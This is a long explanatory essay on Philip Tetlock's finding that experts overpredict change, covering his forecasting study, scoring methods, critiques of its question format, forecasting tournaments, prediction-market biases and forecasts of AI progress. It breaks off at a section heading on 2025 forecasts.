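# Tetlock's finding that experts overpredict change

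## Tetlock's study of expert forecasts, 1984 to 2005

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years asking political experts for the probabilities of future events and then checking what happened. His 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, compares the experts' record with that of well-informed lay people and with simple rules that project the past forward. Tetlock found that experts overpredict change. On average, they gave departures from the status quo a higher probability than the rate at which those departures occurred.

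The finding suggests that people who make or read forecasts should lean towards expecting things to stay as they are. How far to trust that rule depends on how Tetlock asked his questions, what he compared the experts with, and how much of the overprediction the question format alone could have produced.

### The forecasters and their questions

Tetlock recalled in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that he ran his first forecasting exercises in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union. Most of the forecasts had come due by 2003. They looked one, three or five years ahead and covered topics such as leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators, according to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a later paper by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues on a few 25-year questions from the same project.

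Marquette University Law School says there were 284 experts. They typically held a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience in their field, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a short summary of Tetlock's book. They made forecasts both on their own specialties and on subjects they knew little about, so the same person could be an expert on one question and what Tetlock called a dilettante on another. Berkeley undergraduates, who had no professional training, served as a comparison group.

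A typical question offered three options: the status quo, or a change in either direction. Collins gives the example of a government that might retain, lose or strengthen its position at the next election. For economic growth, the options might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, and above 3.25%. Experts rated each option from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10, and Tetlock treated the ratings as probabilities.

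Accounts of the study differ on the number of predictions, probably because of the format. *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives roughly 28,000, in a passage that Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* reproduces. Other descriptions, such as PaperBackSwap's, give 82,361. Three probabilities per question would reconcile the numbers, since a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

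### Baselines and scores

"The status quo will continue" can mean several forecasts. A no-change baseline forecasts that the present state or value will persist. A base-rate baseline gives each outcome a probability equal to how often it occurs in comparable cases. Trend extrapolation forecasts that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. Suppose growth was 1.5% last year and is 2.5% this year. The no-change baseline forecasts 2.5%, which is in the middle band of Collins's example. Trend extrapolation forecasts 3.5%, which is in the top band and counts as change. The base-rate baseline divides its probability among the bands according to how often growth has fallen in each.

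Tetlock scored forecasts on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to those that don't. A forecaster who always repeats the base rates can be perfectly calibrated but still discriminate badly, because they give the same forecast in every case.

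The Brier score, widely used in later forecasting research, combines the two qualities in one number. With three options, the scorer counts the option that occurred as 1 and the others as 0, squares the gap between each of these values and its forecast probability, and adds up the squares. Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

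An invented example shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the status quo holds in 70% of cases and each direction of change occurs in 15%. An expert who cannot tell the cases apart always gives the status quo a 50% chance and each change 25%. When the status quo holds, the expert scores 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375. When something changes, the score is 0.5² + 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.875. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.525.

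| Forecast (status quo / each change) | Score if status quo holds | Score if something changes | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate baseline (70 / 15) | 0.135 | 1.235 | 0.465 |
| The expert (50 / 25) | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.525 |
| Certainty of no change (100 / 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.600 |
| Equal thirds | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

This expert overpredicts change by 20 percentage points and so scores worse than the base-rate baseline. But the expert still beats a rule that is always certain of no change, because that rule takes the maximum penalty in the 30% of cases where change occurs. The rule would beat the expert only if the status quo held more than 75% of the time. Whether experts lose to a rule that predicts the status quo can therefore depend on which rule is used, even on the same questions.

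### How the experts did

According to Collins, the experts were on average slightly more accurate than a forecaster who gives each of three options an equal chance. They also clearly outperformed the undergraduates. The best-known version of the result, however, is that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, with the chimp standing for the equal-chance forecaster. Tetlock and colleagues reject this reading and complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. *Superforecasting* itself contributed to this reading by saying that the average expert was roughly as accurate as the chimp, though it then separates the experts into two groups. One group failed to beat random guessing and did worse than it on longer-range forecasts, while the other beat it by a modest margin.

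In *Everybody's an Expert*, his New Yorker review of the book, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that leading academics were no better than journalists or attentive newspaper readers at reading emerging situations.

LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of Tetlock's book of the same name, reports that forecasters in general gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that experts did so to a greater degree than dilettantes (non-specialists). Experts also overestimated the probability of rare events by more than dilettantes did. The review doesn't report the size of either difference, which limits what can be inferred about the cause.

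The experts differed more sharply when Tetlock sorted them by how they think. He borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs reason from one big theory and confidently extend it to new subjects. Foxes combine many partial theories and doubt that politics is very predictable. Tetlock placed people on the scale by their answers to a questionnaire, so a Marxist and a free-marketeer could both be hedgehogs. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. LeCompte attributes the hedgehogs' worse results to a stronger tendency to overpredict change, whereas foxes were more willing to forecast modest change or none.

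Accounts of the study disagree about which simple rules beat the experts. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reproduces a chart from the book and concludes that simple trend extrapolations, fitted to each case, beat all the humans. According to *Superforecasting*, the better group of experts "only barely beat" rules such as "always predict no change" and "predict the recent rate of change". The two accounts may refer to different versions of the rules or different groupings of the experts, but they agree that the better experts and the simple rules finished close together. Tetlock and colleagues similarly report that experts had trouble beating extrapolation from base rates on leader turnover, policy changes and economic indicators.

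Formal statistical models did much better than either. These were autoregressive distributed lag models, which forecast a variable from its own past values and those of related variables. According to a passage from the book quoted in *Book Review* (2019), the best human forecasters struggled to predict more than 20% of the variability in outcomes, while the models explained 47% on average. The models could forecast change when the data pointed to it, so their lead did not come simply from predicting no change. It suggests that past data contained usable signals of change that the experts missed or misread.

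### Why experts might expect too much change

Tetlock's main psychological explanation is neglect of base rates. He argues in the book that people give more weight to a plausible story of how a government might suddenly collapse than to how often governments have collapsed. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) reprints Tetlock's illustration, a classroom demonstration in which Yale undergraduates competed against a rat. Food appeared at random, on the left side of a maze 60% of the time and on the right 40%. The rat settled on the left and was correct about 60% of the time. The students looked for a pattern, chose each side about as often as food had appeared there, and were correct about 52% of the time.

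Tetlock concluded that political observers who know little except that incumbents win 80% of the time should predict that the incumbent will win. That is sound advice for someone who has to pick a winner, but a forecaster who gives probabilities should say 80%, because a forecast of 100% would be penalized too heavily when the incumbent loses.

The same chapter suggests that change is often rarer than it looks because many social systems counteract disturbances. When oil prices rose sharply in the late 1970s, some observers expected the rise to encourage conservation, exploration and other sources of energy, which would bring prices down again. A forecaster who sees the initial shock but misses the reaction will predict too large a change.

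Tetlock tested the power of stories more directly in the scenario exercises of the book's seventh chapter. He had forecasters imagine in detail how various futures might come about, and compared their probabilities before and after. According to LeCompte's summary, imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, especially when the scenario involved change rather than preserving the status quo. The effect was stronger in experts than in dilettantes and stronger in foxes than in hedgehogs, and adding detail increased it. The forecasters' probabilities for competing futures could add up to well over 100%.

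Suppose a hypothetical forecaster starts with a 70% probability for the status quo and 15% each for change for the better and change for the worse. When asked to think through three separate routes to a change for the worse, the forecaster finds each one believable and gives it 10%. The probability of a change for the worse is now 30%, double the original figure, and the probabilities add up to 115%. Scaling them back to 100% leaves the status quo at 61%, so the forecaster has moved nine points towards change without any new information about the world.

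*An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, Gardner and Tetlock's reply in Cato Unbound to three commentators on their work, describes a related error. People sometimes judge a dam collapse that causes mass drowning in California to be more likely than mass drowning in California from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first.

These exercises are the best evidence for the story explanation, because the researchers changed what people imagined and saw their probability estimates change. But foxes were more suggestible than hedgehogs in the exercises and still overpredicted change less in their ordinary forecasts, so vivid imagination alone can't explain both results. A plausible explanation is that foxes make errors when someone has them work through many possibilities, whereas hedgehogs already have one story in mind and need no prompting. Their later responses fit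 this explanation. When Tetlock pointed out that their probabilities no longer added up, hedgehogs tended to return to their original figures, while foxes kept more of what the scenarios had suggested. LeCompte adds that the exercises seem to have made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes, though the evidence was limited.

Tetlock also blames media demand for bold forecasts. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview, he says a television producer will pick an expert who confidently expects a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks the status quo will probably continue. In the book's data, experts with a more balanced style were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). Tetlock thought that causation ran in both directions, with overconfident people both attracting and seeking attention. Media demand explains why the public hears so many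 forecasts of upheaval, but it is a weaker explanation of why experts overpredicted change in a research study, unless they carried over habits learned in public.

### Could the questions have produced the result?

The economist Bryan Caplan praised the book but objected to its choice of questions. In *Tackling Tetlock* he cites the methodological appendix, which says that questions had to pass the "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Caplan takes "dumb" to mean dumb to a typical expert. On that reading, Tetlock would have excluded questions on which experts agree and are right, and his results would show only that experts are overconfident about controversial matters.

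Caplan's point is fair as a defense of experts' general credibility. It is less clear whether it also undermines the finding about change. Leaving out questions with safe answers, such as whether war would break out in Scandinavia, should raise the share of cases in which something changes, and that by itself makes overprediction harder to find. But choosing questions that experts consider open can also create overprediction. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% risk of a coup, and experts put the risk at 20% in five of them and at zero in the other five. The experts are right on average, but a researcher who drops the five questions they find silly will conclude that they predict twice the true risk.

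This could account for some of the average gap, and even for some of the difference between experts and dilettantes, if the specialists' sense of what was worth asking shaped the list of questions. It explains much less of the difference between foxes and hedgehogs, who faced the same selection. Tetlock also adjusted the scores for question difficulty. LeCompte reports that this helped both groups, but that hedgehogs did not catch up.

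The three-option format creates a more basic problem. Someone with no idea of the answer may give each option a third, which puts two-thirds on change. That is too much whenever the status quo holds more than a third of the time. Even a forecaster who knows the base rates can overpredict change by hedging. In the invented example above, one who moves halfway towards equal thirds out of caution gives the status quo about 52% and change 48%. Change occurs in 30% of cases, so the forecaster overpredicts it by 18 points, nearly as much as the expert in the table. The researchers also decide how wide a band of growth counts as "no change", and with a wide enough band the status quo nearly always holds. The answer scale can raise forecasts of change too. An expert who answers in whole steps from 0 to 10 and thinks an outcome has a 3% chance has to choose between zero and 10%.

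The difference between hedgehogs and foxes suggests that hedging does not fully explain why experts overpredicted change. If it did, the most cautious forecasters should have overpredicted change the most. Hedgehogs overpredicted it more than foxes did, although they were less cautious and used forecasts of 0% and 100% more freely. The experts were also overconfident in general, whereas people who shade their forecasts towards the middle are underconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

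LeCompte's account of the hedgehogs' errors suggests a different explanation. Extreme optimists overestimated change for the better, and extreme pessimists overestimated change for the worse. If an optimist says 60% better, 30% same and 10% worse, and a pessimist says the reverse, their average is 35% for each change and 30% for the status quo. Each forecaster firmly expects change, but because they disagree about its direction, their average looks like the forecast of a group with no opinion.

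This evidence does not rule out that hedging contributed. Foxes and hedgehogs answered in the same format, which may well account for some of the overprediction they shared. The difference between the two groups is the more robust result.

Some critics defended the hedgehogs. The economist John Cochrane suggested that their strength is conditional forecasts (what will follow if a government adopts a certain policy), which the study had not captured. Gardner and Tetlock replied in Cato Unbound that each of his defences had already been discussed, either in the book or in a 2010 symposium in the journal *Critical Review*. They doubted the one about conditional forecasts because they knew of virtually no evidence that experts predict policies better or worse than they predict consequences. They also noted that conditional forecasts are very hard to score, since a forecaster can always say that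 the government didn't adopt quite the right policy.

Gardner and Tetlock found another defence more plausible. Hedgehogs make bold forecasts, so when something very surprising happens, one of them has usually predicted it. They also have a high rate of false alarms, and Gardner and Tetlock wrote that whether the hits justify the false alarms is a value judgment. Someone responsible for preparing for a coup might reasonably want an adviser who warns too often. But this is a reason to act on small probabilities, which the adviser can report without overstating them.

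In *Judging Judgment*, his contribution to the symposium, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) accepted that expert judgment is a poor source of predictions but disputed how widely the result applies. He argued that Tetlock had chosen people for their knowledge of facts over their command of theory and method, so the study tested one kind of expertise. He also warned that statistical forecasts do badly at fundamental breaks from the past, when the old patterns between causes and outcomes stop holding. Every rule that projects the past forward has the same weakness, including a no-change baseline, which misses such breaks because it always predicts that nothing will change.

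## Tournaments and prediction markets since 2011

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a four-year tournament in which five university teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which gave him far more data than his earlier work. The project's thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions about subjects such as pandemics, changes of leader and international negotiations, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

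### The Good Judgment Project

Most questions concerned events between a month and a year away. Kokotajlo reports that the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. That removed the safest cases, in which a no-change baseline is almost always right. But this selection rule doesn't establish how often the status quo outcome occurred on the remaining questions, and Mellers and colleagues give no count. Without one, the project's accuracy figures aren't enough to determine whether its volunteers overpredicted change.

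At least one tournament volunteer thought forecasters overpredicted change. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, which the volunteer posted in 2012, recommends favoring the status quo because many questions concerned possibilities then prominent in the news, which made change easy to imagine. One question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before 10 April 2012. Her party had reported trouble collecting the endorsements she needed, but that problem had kept its candidate off the ballot only once before, in 1981. The volunteer gave the news little weight and scored well. This evidence is anecdotal, and the volunteer took the advice from another participant, whose own results came from a play-money market and were hard to convert into probabilities.

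The same post includes a question on which forecasters expected too little change: whether the number of registered Syrian refugees would exceed 250,000 before April 2013. The count was rising by 1,000 to 2,000 a day, yet several of the volunteer's teammates put the chance at 75%. The number passed 250,000 about six months before the deadline. Extrapolating the trend would have predicted this, unlike a no-change baseline.

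Another question was how far a United Nations food price index would move in a month. The volunteer looked up about a year of past values and found that the index had moved by 3% or more in roughly a third of the months and stayed level in only one. A status quo forecast of exactly no change would usually have been wrong, and the base rates suggested a small move in either direction. The volunteer gave a small rise a 35% probability, the highest of the five options, and the index did rise slightly.

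The project taught many of its volunteers this method, training them to find several sets of comparable cases, and the base rate in each, before considering what was special about the case at hand. Kokotajlo reports that when trained forecasters labeled the principles behind their forecasts, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy. The labels were self-reported, so the link may exist partly because skilled forecasters prefer the method.

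Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters" and grouped them into teams. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, which luck alone can't explain. According to Mellers and colleagues, the superforecasters' average Brier score was about half that of untrained individuals.

### Bias or noise?

Better use of base rates could have raised accuracy by correcting a consistent bias towards predicting change, or by making forecasts less erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to separate such effects and applied it to the tournament data.

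They explain the model's three parts, bias, information and noise, with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who sees the first toss says 0% after tails or 50% after heads, and these forecasts vary with the outcome, which is information. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 0% or 50%, but at random, which is noise.

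In the full model, an event happens if a normally distributed variable Z\*, with mean μ\* and variance 1, is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence, Z₀, has mean μ\* + μ₀, where μ₀ is the bias. The covariance of Z₀ with Z\* is the information, γ₀, and the rest of Z₀'s variance is the noise, δ₀. The forecaster is unaware of the bias and noise, and reports the probability Φ(Z₀/√(1 − γ₀)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average forecast is therefore Φ((μ\* + μ₀)/√(1 + δ₀)).

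Under the formula, noisy forecasters can overpredict rare changes on average without any bias towards change, because a forecast of 10% can err much further upwards than downwards. For an event with a base rate of 10%, a bias of 0.3 with no noise raises the average forecast to 16%, while noise of 1 with no bias raises it to 18%.

Satopää and colleagues code an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it would be a departure from the status quo. The event can be a change, as in "Will Bashar al-Assad be ousted?", or the status quo, as in "Will he remain in office?" A positive bias in the model would therefore mean overprediction of change only if the event in every question were a change.

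Researchers found that training, teamwork and the selection of talent all improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise, even when the training was designed to correct biases. The project's success is therefore weak evidence that its forecasters had overcome a bias towards predicting change. If they did come to overpredict change less, the reduction in noise could be the reason.

### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

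Older forecasts allow a direct comparison with the no-change baseline. As a side project to his original study, Tetlock had asked some forecasters to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the last of these forecasts came due in 2022. In 1988 and 1997 they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a test. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with what happened.

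Their Brier score uses a single squared difference between forecast and outcome, so it runs from 0 to 1, half the range of the three-option version. The no-change baseline scores 1 when a change occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average score equals the frequency of change. The researchers gave the base-rate baseline an unfair advantage by using the true frequencies, which nobody could have known in advance.

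| Topic and horizon | No-change baseline | Base-rate baseline | All forecasters | Specialists | Average forecast minus actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | +2 points |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | +6 |
| Nuclear, all | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | +2 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | −3 |
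| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −1 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −3 |
| Borders, all | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −2 |

The forecasters beat the no-change baseline in every comparison except nuclear weapons over five years, when almost nothing changed. They beat it because they had a good idea of where change would come. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did acquire nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan and North Korea) and 9% to the rest. Other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

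The last column gives little support to a general rule that experts overpredict change. Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, each by about two percentage points. Specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by one point and other forecasters by three, although the researchers had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers on which their careers depend. This is the reverse of the pattern in Tetlock's book, where experts overpredicted change more than dilettantes did. On borders, specialists were no more accurate than the others and underestimated change slightly more.

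Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from these small differences. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance, and chose the countries by hand. Adding Iceland and Fiji to the nuclear list would have lowered the frequency of change. The totals also depend heavily on a few events. If Iran had tested a bomb by 2013, the 25-year frequency would have risen from 12% to 17%, and the six-point overestimate would have shrunk to about one point.

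The answer scale may have hidden some overprediction. It again ran in steps of ten points, and forecasters were told to enter zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. A forecaster who thought that each of twenty countries had a 4% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons would have entered twenty zeros and appeared to expect no change. The rounding could also explain some of the underestimate on borders.

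Forecasters tend to favor the status quo over long horizons because they underestimate how risk accumulates. If the chance of a change is 10% in each five-year period, it is 19% over ten years and 41% over twenty-five, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n periods. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer horizons by less than this. Some may have had good reasons, since the formula assumes that the risk stays constant. Still, someone who overpredicts change in the next year could underpredict it over a generation.

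Forecasts of catastrophes are even harder to judge. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, which improved the specialists' scores relative to the others', but a single 25-year period can't show whether 11% was too high.

### "Nothing ever happens"

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues used their model to compare ways of combining forecasts from the tournaments. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas prediction markets also reduced bias and extracted more information. People trade billions of dollars a month on the two largest markets today, Polymarket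 and Kalshi, and both can be used to check whether traders overpay for contracts that pay out if something changes.

Polymarket's count that 73.3% of its questions resolve "No" has been widely shared, and it suggests that prediction markets overpredict change. In April 2026 the artist Sterling Crispin released a trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens, which bought only "No". It lost money, as Crispin had warned it might, according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*.

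The flaw is that prices already reflect the base rate. A "No" contract that costs 75 cents and wins 73.3% of the time loses 1.7 cents on average. Crispin tried to avoid this by paying at most 65 cents. But the 73.3% applies to all questions together, and "No" costs 65 cents or less only where traders see more reason than usual to expect a "Yes". If their prices are right, a 65-cent "No" wins 65% of the time and the bot breaks even before costs. Knowing that the base rate is high isn't enough to find a mispricing; one has to compare outcomes with prices.

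A "No" resolution also does not mean that the status quo held. If a market splits a ten-candidate election into ten questions, nine will resolve "No" even if the incumbent loses. Such splitting is common. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 46,282 Kalshi contracts that belonged to only 12,403 events. If every event had exactly one winning contract, about 27% of contracts would resolve "Yes", nearly the same as Polymarket's share, even with no tendency for things to stay as they are. The match is partly luck, because the platforms differ and some events have several winners or none, but question design alone could produce a figure like 73% "No".

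A forecast that nothing will happen is also much more likely to be wrong when it covers a list of events than when it covers one. Polymarket sells bundles that win only if none of several unlikely events happens. If ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 40%. Protos reports that two of these bundles, one about Jerome Powell and one about US military strikes, each lost because an event on its list happened.

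### Do traders overpay for "Yes"?

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) provide better evidence of mispricing in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, an analysis of 41.6 million Kalshi trades. They separated "single-name" markets, about one person or company, from "broad-based" markets on subjects such as inflation or share indexes, and "takers", who accept an existing offer, from the "makers" who post it. On single-name markets, "Yes" made up 60.9% of the contracts that takers bought, but only 32.5% of contracts settled "Yes". The figures for broad-based markets were 56.3% and 39.1%.

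Whether takers overpaid depends on the price as well as those gaps, since a contract that wins a third of the time is a bargain at 20 cents. Takers did overpay on single-name markets, where "Yes" cost more than its winning rate justified at every level of probability. Edelstein (2026), in *Better To Bet On ‘No’ In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*, gives the example of contracts priced at around 46 cents, only 21% of which settled "Yes". Before fees, the makers on the other side earned an average of 1.91 cents per contract on single-name markets, compared with 0.82 cents on broad-based markets.

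In one case, the bias outweighed inside information. Kalshi ran a market on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bought "No". Other traders bought so much "Yes" that the makers still finished $29,274 ahead when Bezos did not attend. Makers earned $1.18 million on a similar market about the actor Mark Wahlberg, who also did not attend.

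These results resemble Tetlock's finding because people pay too much for the more eventful answer. But "Yes" on a single-name market is often not a departure from the status quo. Wahlberg had attended three of the previous nine Super Bowls, so neither answer was clearly "no change". Traders may overpay simply because they enjoy betting that something will happen.

Bürgi and colleagues found a different pattern in Kalshi's prices up to April 2025. Cheap contracts, both "Yes" and "No", won less often than their prices implied, and buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money. Expensive contracts won slightly more often than implied. In their regression, a 50-cent "Yes" contract was priced almost exactly fairly. This bias towards unlikely outcomes leads traders to overpredict change only when change is unlikely. When traders are nearly certain that something will change,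 the same bias makes the status quo too expensive.

The two studies are compatible, because single-name markets are a small part of Kalshi and their bias towards "Yes" grew between early 2024 and early 2026. But neither study supports always betting on "No". Some Polymarket prices for "Yes" may even be too low. In an April 2026 calibration check of 7,661 resolved Polymarket questions, prices near 0% and 100% matched outcomes well, while questions priced at about 70% resolved "Yes" 96.5% of the time. Only 29 questions were in that price range, which is too few to establish a bias.

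Military events are the clearest exception to "nothing ever happens". *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*, a 2026 report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, examines bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Across Polymarket, 14% of these longshots won, compared with 52% on military and defense questions. In the hours before the US struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, traders placed 19 such bets on markets for specific days, and eight accounts made a combined $1.8 million.

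ACDC attributes the winning bets to inside information, since many people know about a military operation before it begins. If so, the bets are better evidence of who was trading than of a general tendency to underestimate change. The 52% is also a share of bets, and many bets can be placed on one event, so it doesn't mean that half of all unlikely military actions took place.

Even so, the market as a whole took the strike on Iran more seriously than many specialists did. Prediction markets gave strikes that week a 58% chance, while many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect, according to a Council on Foreign Relations article cited in Asterisk (2026). Markets have also missed large changes. Shortly before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, Kalshi traders gave only a 3% chance that German COVID cases would pass a certain threshold, and cases then passed it.

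## Forecasts of AI progress since 2019

Tetlock found that experts overpredict change, but most of his questions concerned governments, borders and economies, which usually change slowly. AI systems have improved quickly, so people who forecast AI could easily make the opposite mistake. They have often underestimated progress on test scores, though they overestimated growth in some other measures, such as computing power.

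### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The forecasts ranged from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked those forecasts for bias.

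Each forecast assigned probabilities across a range of possible values. If the forecasts are unbiased, half of the results should fall above the forecast median, a tenth below the 10th percentile, and so on. Results that cluster near the top of the forecast ranges mean that forecasters expected too little progress. Across the 69 questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread.

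The overall result obscured errors in opposite directions. AI systems improved faster than forecast on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare them. Computing power and the number of research papers grew more slowly than forecast. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, grew slightly more slowly than forecast, but chance could explain that gap.

Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. One computing measure covered the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend on conference schedules. The forecasts were also poor overall and only narrowly beat a rule that gave every value in the allowed range an equal chance. When forecasts were too high, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th percentile and median.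 If the forecasters were calibrated, results would fall between the two four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

An earlier analysis, which Prieto cites, examined 64 AI questions in July 2021 and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. But a year later, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, were far above what most forecasters had thought likely. Because the two analyses cover different questions, they can't show whether forecasters had become more cautious or the field had sped up.

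### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The table gives the probabilities the groups assigned to what happened.

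| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad question has an obvious status quo outcome, since no AI system had performed at gold-medal level in 2022. On the 0-to-1 Brier score, where lower is better, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast scores 0.955 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.835. A no-change forecast, which gives the event zero probability, scores 1, so the superforecasters did only slightly better.

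The same advances in language models contributed to all four results, so they are not independent surprises. The tournament also closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when forecasters had less reason to expect rapid progress than they soon would. Even so, the domain experts had access to the same public evidence as the superforecasters and assigned two and a half times as much probability to what happened.

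Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, predicting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

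Specialists in AI and climate technology expected more change than the superforecasters did, much as Tetlock's experts had expected more than the dilettantes. The specialists were therefore more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

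Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat either the no-change baseline or trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or slow-moving quantities that stayed on trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

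On the three written benchmarks, scores rose by more than the forecasters expected, so predicting no change from 2022 levels would have missed by even more than predicting modest progress. The no-change baseline's overall success must have come from other questions, and it does not show that the baseline works well for AI.

AI may be unusual even among technologies. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tel Aviv University researchers studied about a million resolved forecasts from four platforms and found them well calibrated overall. But the forecast probabilities of technology events were too high, according to *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* (בליזובסקי, 2026), a Hebrew article about the study. The technology category is much broader than AI, and here too an event isn't necessarily a change, but the result is more like the climate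 forecasts than the AI ones.

### Continuity of level and continuity of trend

When a quantity is already changing, "things will stay as they are" can mean that its level will stay the same or that its trend will continue. Suppose a benchmark score is 50% and has risen by ten points a year. Three years ahead, the no-change baseline gives 50% and trend extrapolation gives 80%. A forecaster who predicts 65% overpredicts change relative to the no-change baseline but underpredicts it relative to the trend.

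Only the outcome can show whether a forecast score of 65% was too high or too low. Before then, advice to lean towards the status quo is ambiguous, because it could mean lowering the forecast towards 50% or raising it towards 80%. The ambiguity matters less for a question such as whether a government will fall, where there is usually no steady trend to project.

Extrapolating a trend also requires choices. On a straight line, this benchmark would reach 100% after five years and an impossible 110% after six, so growth has to slow at some point. Company revenue has no such ceiling and often grows by a multiple each year, so a forecaster who adds last year's increase in dollars will get a much lower figure than one who applies last year's growth rate.

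### Forecasts for 2025

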